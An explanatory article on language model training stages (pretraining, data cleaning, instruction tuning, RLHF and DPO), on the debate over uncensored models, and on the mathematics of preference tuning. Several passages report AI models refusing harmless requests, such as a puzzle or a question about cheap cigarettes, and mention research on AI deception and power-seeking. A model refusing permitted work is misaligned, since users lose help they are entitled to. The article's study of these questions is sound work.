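# Whether to Align Language Models to Human Preferences or Only Clean Their Training Data

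## The stages of training a language model, and what could be left out

Most chat assistants are language models that developers first train to predict text and then tune towards answers that people prefer. The question is whether the second step improves the models, or whether developers would do better to rely on well-chosen training text alone.

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. Every stage of training adjusts the same parameters (the model's internal numbers). The stages differ in the text they use and in the signal that determines how the parameters change.

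This section uses Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, as its example because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and several variants, including Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning first. The section follows Instruct because it is closer to the ordinary chat assistant.

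### From web pages to a base model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens. Roughly three quarters came from web pages, 14 per cent from academic papers and 7 per cent from computer code, with most of the rest from mathematical pages. Training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the text. Nobody marks the model's outputs as good or bad, and each token in a careful article counts the same as one in a spiteful comment.

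Much selection happens before that, however. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They blocked the addresses of known spam and adult sites and removed documents that were too short, too repetitive or not in English, which cut the pool by 84.6 per cent. Removing duplicates brought it down to 9.7 billion documents. They also used another language model to find academic papers and other PDFs that exposed private information, and removed them. They then sorted the web pages into 24 topics and graded them with a quality classifier, a small program that scores how closely a page resembles examples of good text. The grade determines how often a page appears in the training data. In one illustration from the report, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times.

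All this is data cleaning, which means removing, rewriting or labelling unwanted text before a model trains on it. Removal alone is called filtering. Most of Olmo 3's cleaning targets junk rather than morally objectionable text, but its quality classifier isn't entirely neutral. The classifier's examples of good text came from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, and from three collections of instructions and chat, including WildChat, which contains people's real conversations with chatbots. The classifier therefore favours pages that read like helpful answers, so a judgement about what a good answer looks like shapes the data before the model starts training.

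Midtraining is a last, shorter part of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens. The model still learns by predicting the next token. About a third of the material is high-grade web pages and papers, and most of the rest is mathematics, code, and questions with answers, much of it written by other language models. About 6 per cent is instruction data (example requests with responses), and another 8 per cent is worked reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues kept such material out of the first stage and added it here to prepare the model for later tuning. The model then trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to learn to handle long documents.

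The result is a base model, meaning one that has been pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions. But Olmo 3's base model has already trained on about 16 million documents of instruction data, so it reflects more than ordinary web text. Many developers release a model's parameters without disclosing its pretraining or midtraining data. An outsider comparing the "base" and "tuned" versions of such a model cannot tell how much tuning material the base version had already trained on.

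### One question, two kinds of output

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between a base model and a tuned one with the question "What breed dog is the smallest?" The chat version of Meta's Llama 2 produces a recognisable answer, which includes thanks for the question, the name of the breed (Chihuahua), and its weight and length.

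A base model treats the same line as text to continue. According to Lin and colleagues, base models tend to repeat a request, add more questions, supply related background, or give an answer that is incoherent or not very helpful. A plausible continuation of the question about dogs would be another question, about the largest breed, since such lines often appear in quizzes. The base model may well have the information to answer, but nothing in plain pretraining marks the line as a request from someone waiting for a reply.

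### Instruction tuning and preference tuning

Instruction tuning supplies that missing convention by training the model further on example requests with good answers. Many papers call it supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now it imitates these answers. Olmo 3 Instruct trained on about 2.15 million examples at this stage, including some 300,000 prompts from WildChat, large sets of mathematics, coding and tool-use tasks, and about 110,000 examples on safety. Other language models wrote many of the replies. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from older models, such as GPT-3.5, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

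Instruction tuning trains a model to copy example replies, without comparing one reply with another. Human judgement enters when people decide which requests to include, whose answers to copy and which examples to throw away. If the examples contain refusals, the model learns to refuse.

Preference tuning is further training on judgements of which of several answers is better, so the model learns from bad answers as well as good ones. Critics propose dropping this step. For Olmo 3 Instruct, it covers about 260,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, reports that both Olmo 3 variants share a round of instruction tuning on reasoning examples. Instruct then goes through its own instruction tuning, followed by preference tuning and then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

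The dispute over preference tuning is mainly about what it does to a model's behaviour, not the money saved by leaving it out. Building the base model took over 90 per cent of Olmo 3's computing. For the first 32-billion-parameter Think model, pretraining and midtraining lasted about 47 days and all the later tuning about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

### How RLHF and DPO work

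The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju's *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) describes it in three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the pretrained model to imitate them. This is instruction tuning under another name.
2. **Reward model.** Raters compare answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would probably favour.
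3. **Optimisation.** The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually one called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the model moves away from its state after the demonstrations, which discourages it from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The version that Li and colleagues describe also rewards continued success at predicting ordinary pretraining text.

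Raters judge a limited sample of answers, and the reward model then scores a far larger number that no person reads. Any bias the raters have, such as a preference for long or confident answers, can pass into the reward model and from there into the language model.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does not use a reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. The model does not have to generate new answers during training. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it still depends on judgements about which answer is better.

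Researchers use the term "RLHF" loosely. Li and colleagues, for instance, count supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO as three variants of it. A claim about what "RLHF" does to a model may therefore be about a model that was never trained on preference comparisons.

### AI raters and automatic checking

Preference data now often comes from language models instead of people. Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs come from two main sources, and no person ranked the answers in either. For one set, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better answer. For the other, GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models, and the team used the worst as the rejected one. With both methods, the preferred answer tended to be longer, so in the conversational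 data the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

People still shape the result indirectly by choosing the judge, writing its instructions and correcting for biases they dislike, as the limit on length shows. Ettinger and colleagues say that earlier work used preference tuning mainly to align models with human values, whereas they use it largely to improve skills such as reasoning. An objection to the tastes of human raters does not apply directly to a model like this one, but it might apply indirectly, since the judge is itself a tuned chat model with its own biases.

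Some reinforcement learning doesn't require people to say which of two answers they prefer. In the last stage of Olmo 3's training, a program compares the model's answer to a math problem with a reference answer and gives one point if they match, otherwise none. Test cases check code, and simple functions check whether a reply follows explicit constraints in the request. People must still choose the problems and make sure the reference answers are right.

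This method works only where a program can check the answer, and no such program can establish whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3's training instead uses a language model to grade each answer between 0 and 1, which amounts to using an AI rater again. General chat accounts for about 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts in Instruct's reinforcement learning, though some of those come with a reference answer to grade against.

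Developers also don't have to use every stage. In a separate branch called RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without instruction tuning or preference tuning first. A developer could use automatic checking without preference tuning, or stop after instruction tuning.

### The options that the debate confuses

People who want to leave models "unaligned" may mean different kinds of models. Uncensored models, such as those the developer Eric Hartford has released, follow instructions but seldom refuse, so they differ from both base models and models trained on cleaned data.

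| Option | What it is | Which human judgements enter, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | Pretraining on text more or less as collected | The views and habits of the people who wrote the text, and the developer's choice of sources |
| Base model on cleaned data | Pretraining on text that the developer has filtered, rewritten or labelled | The same, plus the developer's rules and examples of good and bad text, applied before training |
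| Cleaned data plus instruction tuning | The model above, with further training on example requests and answers | The same, plus the choice of requests and model answers, including whether any of them refuse |
| Uncensored model | A model that follows instructions but whose training or later alteration makes refusals rare | The developer's decision that most refusals are unwanted, plus whatever judgements shaped the model or the example answers it started from |
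| Preference-tuned model | Usually an instruction-tuned model with further training on comparisons between answers | All the judgements behind the starting model, plus those of raters, of the people who instruct them, or of an AI judge and its makers |

The first row is rare, because even a developer with no interest in a model's conduct will remove spam and duplicates. The second row includes adding text as well as removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did both in separate versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. For one version, they used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI systems, which caught 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. For another, they left the data unfiltered and added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, so someone had to decide what counted as behaving well.

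Training on data alone therefore moves human judgement to an earlier stage, where it works less directly. A person who filters text must guess how a document will affect a model that does not exist yet, while a rater can object to an actual answer. The rater's advantage is smaller if people judge answers poorly, and much of the case against preference tuning depends on the claim that they do.

### Three aims under one word

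"Alignment" also covers several goals. Lin and colleagues describe the usual tuning process as an attempt to meet human expectations of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Roughly, this means the model should follow instructions, say what is true and avoid doing harm.

A model can do well at one of these goals and badly at another. If a user asks for a persuasive article claiming that a safe medicine is dangerous, an obedient model will write it, even though the article is false and could harm readers. A model that declines every medical question says nothing false, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know a dose. Truthfulness can also conflict with preference, as when a user would rather hear that a flawed business plan is sound.

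The goal of avoiding harm covers different kinds of harm. Tice and colleagues aimed their added documents at deception and power-seeking by AI systems. They note that Olmo 3's safety examples deal mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous help, and with toxic language. Evidence about one kind of harm may be of little use in judging the other.

Olmo 3 Instruct's data for instruction tuning and preference tuning includes separate collections for instruction following and safety. The list of sources has no separate category for truthfulness, which is taught mainly through subjects where answers can be right or wrong, such as mathematics and science. Safety examples appear in both stages, with about 110,000 in instruction tuning and about 27,000 of the prompts in preference tuning. Dropping preference tuning alone would not get rid of the refusals that some critics consider excessive,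 because most of the material that teaches models to refuse comes earlier.

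## The arguments for leaving models unaligned, and the replies

Eric Hartford argues for leaving models unaligned in his essay *Uncensored Models* (2023), writing as someone who builds such models. He is a former Microsoft software engineer, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has funded his work with a grant, as 404 Media reported in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*. By "unaligned" he means uncensored models, not base models, since every model he discusses has been instruction-tuned.

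### Hartford's four arguments

Hartford thinks it is plainly good for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, such as how to make a bomb, and he calls OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes. It also protects the company politically and legally. But he also wants uncensored models to exist alongside aligned ones, for four reasons.

1. **Culture.** ChatGPT, in his view, reflects American popular culture and American law, with a liberal and progressive bias. For the political claim Hartford linked to an article from the Brookings Institution and to reports by Fox News, the New York Post and The Decoder. He argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other group deserve a model of their own, and that no single alignment is the correct one.
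2. **Legitimate uses.** A novelist may need characters who torture and murder, as *Game of Thrones* does, yet many aligned models refuse to help. Hartford also defends erotic role-play and plain curiosity, since wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one.
3. **Ownership.** His toaster, car and knife do what he wants, and he expects the same of a model on his own computer. Quixi AI, the group he founded, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its values.
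4. **Composability.** People who want to choose their own alignment need an unaligned, instruction-following model to add it to.

dphn's *Dolphin 2.2 70B*, which describes a model in a series Hartford started, applies the fourth argument by advising users to add their own alignment layer before offering the model as a service. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* adds a commercial reason: companies that rent a model from OpenAI or Google must accept one alignment for every application, and the vendor can change it without telling them.

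Other developers have taken similar positions. Nous Research announced its Hermes 4 models in 2025 as "neutrally aligned" and free of censorship. In *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company promised users "the broadest agency in exploration". VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* described the Hermes 4 release as part of a fight over who should control access to advanced AI.

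Researchers can settle some of these points by experiment. They can measure how often aligned models refuse harmless requests, and test whether rules added to an uncensored model work as well as rules trained in earlier. Evidence about likely harm is also relevant to whose values a model should have and how to weigh an owner's wishes against a stranger's safety, but it can't settle either question.

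### What the uncensored models learned from ChatGPT

To make his models, Hartford took answers that ChatGPT had written, removed the refusals and the answers he considered biased, and trained a base model on the rest. OpenAI had used RLHF to train ChatGPT, so Hartford's models learned to imitate a preference-tuned model's answers, including their organisation, level of explanation and tone.

Hartford explains that a model trained on ChatGPT's answers also picks up ChatGPT's alignment. He presents this as a problem with refusals and bias, but the model also picks up whatever makes the answers useful. His models may show that an assistant can work well without refusing, but they aren't evidence of how good an assistant would be if nobody's preferences had shaped it.

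Later models in the series also depend on other developers' models. Dolphin 3.0's developers thank another group for the reward model they used to filter their training data, and Cognitive Computations also used DeepSeek-V3 to add to that data. According to Featherless' *Dolphin X1 8B* (2025), that model starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant. Quixi AI lists both "unalignment" and DPO, a form of preference tuning, among its interests. These developers object to other people's choices about what a model should refuse, not to preference tuning as a technique.

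### Whether alignment makes answers worse

None of Hartford's four arguments depends on uncensored models giving better answers. The press added that claim. In 2023, Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models* attributed aligned models' weaker performance to the alignment tax, the loss of capability caused by alignment training, and said much of that loss came from RLHF.

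The magazine relied partly on OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which it took to show that the model was more accurate, more factual and more confident before RLHF. The report contradicts most of this. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF version 74.0 per cent. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF brought a large improvement. The magazine was closer to the truth about confidence, because the model's calibration, the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right, got worse after the later tuning.

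Its other evidence was weaker:

- One of Hartford's models, Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, ranked among the top models on a public leaderboard. But the ordinary Wizard-Vicuna had also learned from ChatGPT's answers, so the ranking did not compare a model shaped by human preferences with one that wasn't.
- Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research, who had studied an early version of GPT-4, said in a talk that its drawings of a unicorn became much worse after safety training. He was well placed to notice, but a decline in one drawing task doesn't establish a general one.
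- Reddit users complained that ChatGPT's answers had deteriorated as OpenAI added restrictions. They could not know what else OpenAI had changed.
- Meta's LIMA model, tuned on only 1,000 curated examples, beat GPT-4 in 43 per cent of cases by the magazine's account. That is impressive for so little tuning, but it leaves GPT-4 at least level in the other 57 per cent.
- A paper on reward models found that too much optimisation against them can make the real quality of answers fall. This is a genuine weakness of RLHF, though it may be a reason to stop the optimisation sooner and not to skip it.

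The evidence available in 2023 therefore supported the claim that alignment made models less well calibrated and perhaps worse at particular tasks, but not that it made them less accurate in general. Exam scores would also not show a loss of variety in a model's writing, which researchers have measured separately.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Hartford's complaint about legitimate uses has better support, some of it from OpenAI. The company acknowledged that after RLHF its models could become too cautious and refuse innocent requests. It traced some unwanted behaviour to rater instructions that were not specific enough.

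A model's refusal of safe requests can be a reason to change its tuning as well as a reason to drop it. An early version of GPT-4, for instance, would not say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI wrote rules for judging replies, had GPT-4 classify replies by those rules, and used the results as an extra reward during RLHF. The model was rewarded for refusing dangerous requests but also for answering requests known to be safe. A later version suggested discount shops and duty-free counters, and included a warning about smoking.

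Some refusals come from instruction tuning instead. The data Hartford started from included a word puzzle in which a spy hides "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations. In the example answer, the assistant refused to help, saying that espionage is illegal or unethical.

Base models don't always comply with requests either. *MLLMEraser*, a 2025 paper about making models forget material, describes the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B as refusing sensitive requests without specialised alignment, including one for a false product review to mislead customers. This is a case study, so it cannot show how common such refusals are, and the model's pretraining data may have included chatbot-style refusals. Still, it suggests that a model without later alignment isn't necessarily a blank slate for its owners' rules.

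The dispute about refusals now extends beyond fiction and curiosity to requests for help evading rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) concerns models that refuse such requests even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A developer can't fix these refusals just by counting how often they happen, because whether a rule is unjust is a moral question.

### Accidental and intentional harm

Much of the argument over safety depends on who is likely to cause the harm. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar mainly discuss RLHF, but they extend their argument to instruction tuning and to instructions developers put in prompts.

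Accidental harm occurs when a chatbot produces something offensive or dangerous that its user did not seek. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could produce bigoted stereotypes after an opening as ordinary as "Two Muslims walked into a". Narayanan and colleagues argue that RLHF largely solved this problem and made ChatGPT possible as a consumer product. A couple of weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta released Galactica, then withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. This history makes their claim plausible, but the models also differed in ways other than RLHF, so controlled comparisons of the same model before and after tuning are better evidence.

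Intentional harm is different because the user wants the harmful output and will work to get it. A government can train its own model. A scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove the alignment from an open model, or use an existing uncensored model. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that alignment is no defence against such people, and that society should protect the things they attack, such as social media and software.

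Casual misuse, such as a teenager using a chatbot to write harassing messages, falls between these cases. Narayanan and colleagues consider alignment one useful defence among several against it, since a company can also monitor its service and block abusive users. They compare preventing such misuse to content moderation, where a single failure usually does limited damage. They make an exception for models with access to people's private data, where one failure can be serious.

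Their analysis supports Hartford's concession about public services. It also weakens a common objection to his models. According to the First Amendment Coalition, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, has warned that propagandists could easily retrain an uncensored chatbot to spread a particular lie in endless variations. But they could also retrain an aligned open model, so withdrawing the uncensored ones would remove only part of the risk.

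The distinction depends on Narayanan and colleagues' observation that ordinary people use products and don't have the time or expertise to install and alter an open model. That assumption has become less secure because dphn and Nous Research both offer their models through chat websites. A teenager who would never install a model can use a website, so casual misuse depends partly on whether the company behind the site adds its own safeguards.

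Autonomous systems can also cause harm that no user intended. Narayanan and colleagues expected alignment to become more important as models gained autonomy. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) give this as one reason not to stop alignment research, even though their paper is a warning about how governments and companies can abuse its methods. They also cite reported suicides that they link to missing or faulty alignment. These cases are hard to interpret, because faulty alignment is a reason to tune models better as well as a reason to tune them at all.

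### Owners' rights and other people's interests

Hartford published a reply to his own essay, titled *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, in which he asked GPT-4 to explain why he was wrong and then to defend him. GPT-4 will write for either side on request, so its support for a position is not evidence for that position, but its arguments can still be judged on their merits.

One reply to the toaster comparison is that a toaster rarely affects anyone other than its owner, while a model can help its owner harass strangers or spread false stories. Another is that if every group deserves a model, extremist movements do too. A third is that a model without ethical alignment might give inaccurate answers, which is a factual claim that needs testing.

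In the defence, GPT-4 places responsibility on the user, just as the law punishes bad drivers instead of banning driving. The same comparison can support the other side, because governments also license drivers and set safety standards for cars. It shows that a useful technology can be worth having despite its dangers, but not how many safeguards manufacturers should build in. Hartford judged that both sides had some validity but that his own argument was stronger and "of course, correct".

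An opinion piece in Fast Company Middle East makes a more measured argument. It accepts that unrestricted chatbots would cause harm, but argues that the level of restriction with the greatest net benefit is much lower than the present one. This makes part of the dispute an empirical question. Answering it would require estimates of the harm that chatbot restrictions prevent and the losses they cause, which comparisons with deaths from cars and electricity can't provide.

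Ball and Hackemann set out the libertarian position in their 2026 paper without adopting it. On this view, adults should decide for themselves what to read and write. People can write extremist pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody requires Microsoft to inspect each document. The comparison is weaker when a model supplies dangerous knowledge the user lacks, because a word processor doesn't do that.

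American law gives owners and developers a lot of freedom. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Washington Post (*X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'*, 2025) that broad restrictions on hateful but legal speech by AI tools would violate constitutional protections, though he thought a developer might still be liable if a tool defamed someone. But these protections limit what a government may forbid, so a company that trains its own model to refuse certain requests isn't violating a user's right to free speech. A developer's legal right to release an uncensored model also doesn't show that releasing it is wise.

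Some people who favour alignment support Hartford's argument about culture. Ball and Hackemann want many competing models because they doubt that any one can be fully neutral, but they propose a choice of differently aligned models. For a model to reflect Muslim or Christian values, someone must select those values and train or instruct the model accordingly. Hartford accepts this when he argues for composable alignment, so his argument is more about who should control alignment than whether to do it.

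### Cleaning data requires a standard too

One reader of Hartford's essay asked how Hartford could identify biased answers automatically, and whether removing them would just give the model his own bias instead. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but to call an answer biased, someone needs an idea of what an unbiased answer would be. If Hartford removes an answer because he finds it too progressive, he makes the same kind of judgement he criticises OpenAI for.

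The objection applies more strongly to pretraining data. Someone who cleans it must decide whether a medical description is pornographic, whether a historical speech is hateful, and whether a disputed claim is misinformation. Someone who labels such text instead of removing it must still decide on each label.

Ball and Hackemann give examples from China in which data cleaning and later tuning serve the same censorship. Citing press reports, they describe companies that filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords for material that violates "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Regulators reportedly require companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that models must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party.

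Filtering can also be harder to reverse than tuning. Ball and Hackemann describe its effects as fundamental because a model cannot supply information missing from its pretraining data unless someone adds that information through later training or the prompt. They consider the effects of tuning shallower because further training can remove them. Pretraining is so expensive that few outsiders could repeat it with the missing text included. An owner who distrusts a developer's values therefore has a better chance of changing a tuned model than of recovering knowledge the model never acquired.

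Censorship can even spread to models whose developers did not intend it. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship had shaped the available Chinese text. Leaving the training data uncleaned would preserve that influence, but correcting the data would require someone to decide what a fairer body of text should contain.

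Some standards are still better than others. Removing duplicate pages is less contentious than removing political criticism, and a developer who publishes the rules lets others dispute them. But anyone who calls a model or dataset "neutral", including Nous Research when it describes a model that way, needs to define the word.

### Preferences as the wrong target

Some people who want aligned models object to preference tuning on philosophical grounds. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences represent human values poorly and should not be the goal of alignment.

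Their criticism begins with how researchers model choice. Methods such as RLHF usually assume that people choose better options more often, but make mistakes. A common version is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is its utility (a number for how good it is to the person choosing), E means the expected value, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. Suppose one answer has a utility 1 point higher than another. If β is 0, a rater picks each answer half the time. If β is 1, the rater picks the better answer about 73 per cent of the time, and if β is 3, about 95 per cent. A reward model estimates the utilities from many such choices.

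The formula assumes that one number can rank every answer. A rater might find one condolence letter kinder and another more honest, with no settled view of how to weigh the two. The rater can still choose one when asked, but that choice may not reflect a complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of choices leaves out much of what matters. They accept a single score for limited tasks, such as maths homework, where people can usually agree how to weigh correctness against length.

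People's preferences also change as they learn, reflect, and adapt to their circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones. An assistant that tries to satisfy a person's current preferences might shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with an AI system helps to form preferences, so user satisfaction alone can't show whether the system respected users' choices or shaped what they wanted.

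Combining several people's preferences creates more difficulties. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi offers one justification for adding them up. If each person and the AI system meet certain conditions of rational choice, share the same beliefs about the world, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility must be a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Each numbered U is one person's utility for outcome x, and each w is that person's weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people meet these conditions or that their utilities are always comparable. They also object that the comparisons collected for RLHF often measure something other than utility. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, while the stories' writers have a reasonable objection. If most raters miss a form of discrimination, counting every judgement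 equally will carry that failure into the model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They point out that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether it satisfies their own desires. A rater's comparison is then evidence about a standard, and developers can improve that evidence by asking better questions or giving more weight to the judgments of people a harm would affect.

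This criticism gives little support to relying on training text alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even strong language models have struggled to reproduce human judgements on subtle moral questions, and doubt that imitation will reliably teach moral reasoning. They suggest training general assistants on human judgements about what a good assistant should do.

Such an assistant would respect its user's values and leave difficult personal choices to the user, which would address part of Hartford's complaint about control. But it might also try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone, and refuse to help if the user asked it to harm others directly. Hartford does not want the model on his computer to argue with him.

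## What theory predicts about imitation, data cleaning and preference tuning

Each stage of training adjusts a model to increase the value of some formula. These formulas are simple enough that we can calculate what a model would write if training worked perfectly, so part of the dispute over preference tuning can be treated mathematically. Real training only approximates this ideal, so the predictions still need to be tested in experiments.

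### Imitation copies errors along with facts

In pretraining, developers look for the parameters that make the training text as probable as possible. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the objective for one document as its log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

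Here x is the document, x₁ is its first token, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gives to the second token after the first. Training increases this sum, totaled over all documents.

A logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so training heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something that occurs in the text. Suppose a question appears many times in the training data, followed by a correct answer 50 per cent of the time, a flattering error 30 per cent of the time, and "I do not know" 20 per cent of the time. A model that matches these frequencies, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has an average log-probability of −1.03 (using natural logarithms), which is the highest possible. A more truthful model that gives the answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 averages −1.55, so training favours the less truthful model.

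The formula has no term for truth, so if a misconception is common in the training text, a well-trained base model will repeat it about as often as the text does. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, says models also pick up insults, private information and over-represented viewpoints this way.

Instruction tuning applies the same formula to example answers. So in theory, an uncensored model trained on ChatGPT's answers, like Hartford's, will also repeat ChatGPT's mistakes about as often as they occur in the examples.

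### Filtering depends on a score

Filtering uses the same formula but leaves some documents out of the total. In Korbak and colleagues' version, a function R scores every sentence or line, and a document x contributes

log p(x) if its average score is above t, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold t is a percentile of the scores. A developer who sets it at the 30th percentile drops the worst-scoring 30 per cent of documents and trains longer on the rest.

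The score is itself a preference judgement, and Korbak and colleagues describe it as an estimate of what people prefer. To score offensive language, they used Detoxify, a classifier trained on labelled comments. They adopted a definition of toxicity that covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. To score code, they counted breaches of a published style guide.

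Dropping a document removes it from training but, unlike penalising it, doesn't teach the model that such text is unwanted. And since the score is an average, a long, mostly mild article can stay in the data even if it contains one vile sentence.

Instead of keeping or discarding each passage, another objective that Korbak and colleagues tested weights it in proportion to exp(R/β), where R is the passage's score and β controls how much the score matters. If training works perfectly, the model gives each passage a probability proportional to its frequency in the text multiplied by exp(R/β). Preference tuning leads to a formula of the same form.

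### Preference tuning reweights the answers a model already gives

For a given question, let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, let q(y) be the probability after tuning, and let r(y) be the reward model's score for it. RLHF looks for the q that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p)

The first term is the average reward of the tuned model's answers. The second is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, taken here to be the base model for simplicity. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

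KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

This measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical, and it grows as the tuned model gives more probability to answers that the base model seldom gave. The coefficient β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the base model, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. In the earlier formula for human choice, β instead measured how reliably a person picks the better option.

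A few lines of algebra give the best possible q.

1. Combine the two terms into one sum: J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / [p(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).
2. The quantities in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Let Z be their total, and define q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which does add up to 1.
3. Rewrite the sum in terms of q*: J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*).
4. The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when q and q* are the same, so J is largest when q = q*.

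The ideal result of preference tuning is therefore

new probability ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Korbak reads this as a case of Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

Because the formula multiplies the old probability, an answer the base model never gives still has zero probability after tuning. The result also depends only on differences in reward, so if raters score two answers equally, their relative odds don't change.

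DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. This is possible because solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(q*(y)/p(y)) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when two answers to the same question are compared.

The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, as Korbak points out, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. He cites studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which training for reward alone made the output less fluent and less varied. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so better raters alone would not prevent it.

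### A worked example

The invented question has base probabilities of 0.5 for the correct answer, 0.3 for the flattering error and 0.2 for "I do not know", and β is 0.5 in this example. If the raters enjoy flattery and score the answers 1, 1.5 and 0, dividing each score by β and taking the exponential gives multipliers of about 7.4, 20.1 and 1. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 3.69, 6.03 and 0.20, which add up to 9.92. Dividing each product by 9.92 gives the second row of the table.

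More accurate raters might score the same answers 1.5, 0 and 1, which gives the third row. For the last row, the developer uses no raters and removes 80 per cent of the error from the training text. That leaves 0.5, 0.06 and 0.2, which add up to 0.76.

| Model | Correct answer | Flattering error | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model on the original text | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Preference-tuned, raters who like flattery | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
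| Preference-tuned, accurate raters | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Base model on cleaned text | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

In this example, cleaning the data works better than preference tuning if the raters like flattery, but worse if they are accurate. The filter in the example was good, but a developer who found the flattering error convincing would have left it in the data. We therefore can't tell from theory alone which method is better until someone measures how good real raters and filters are.

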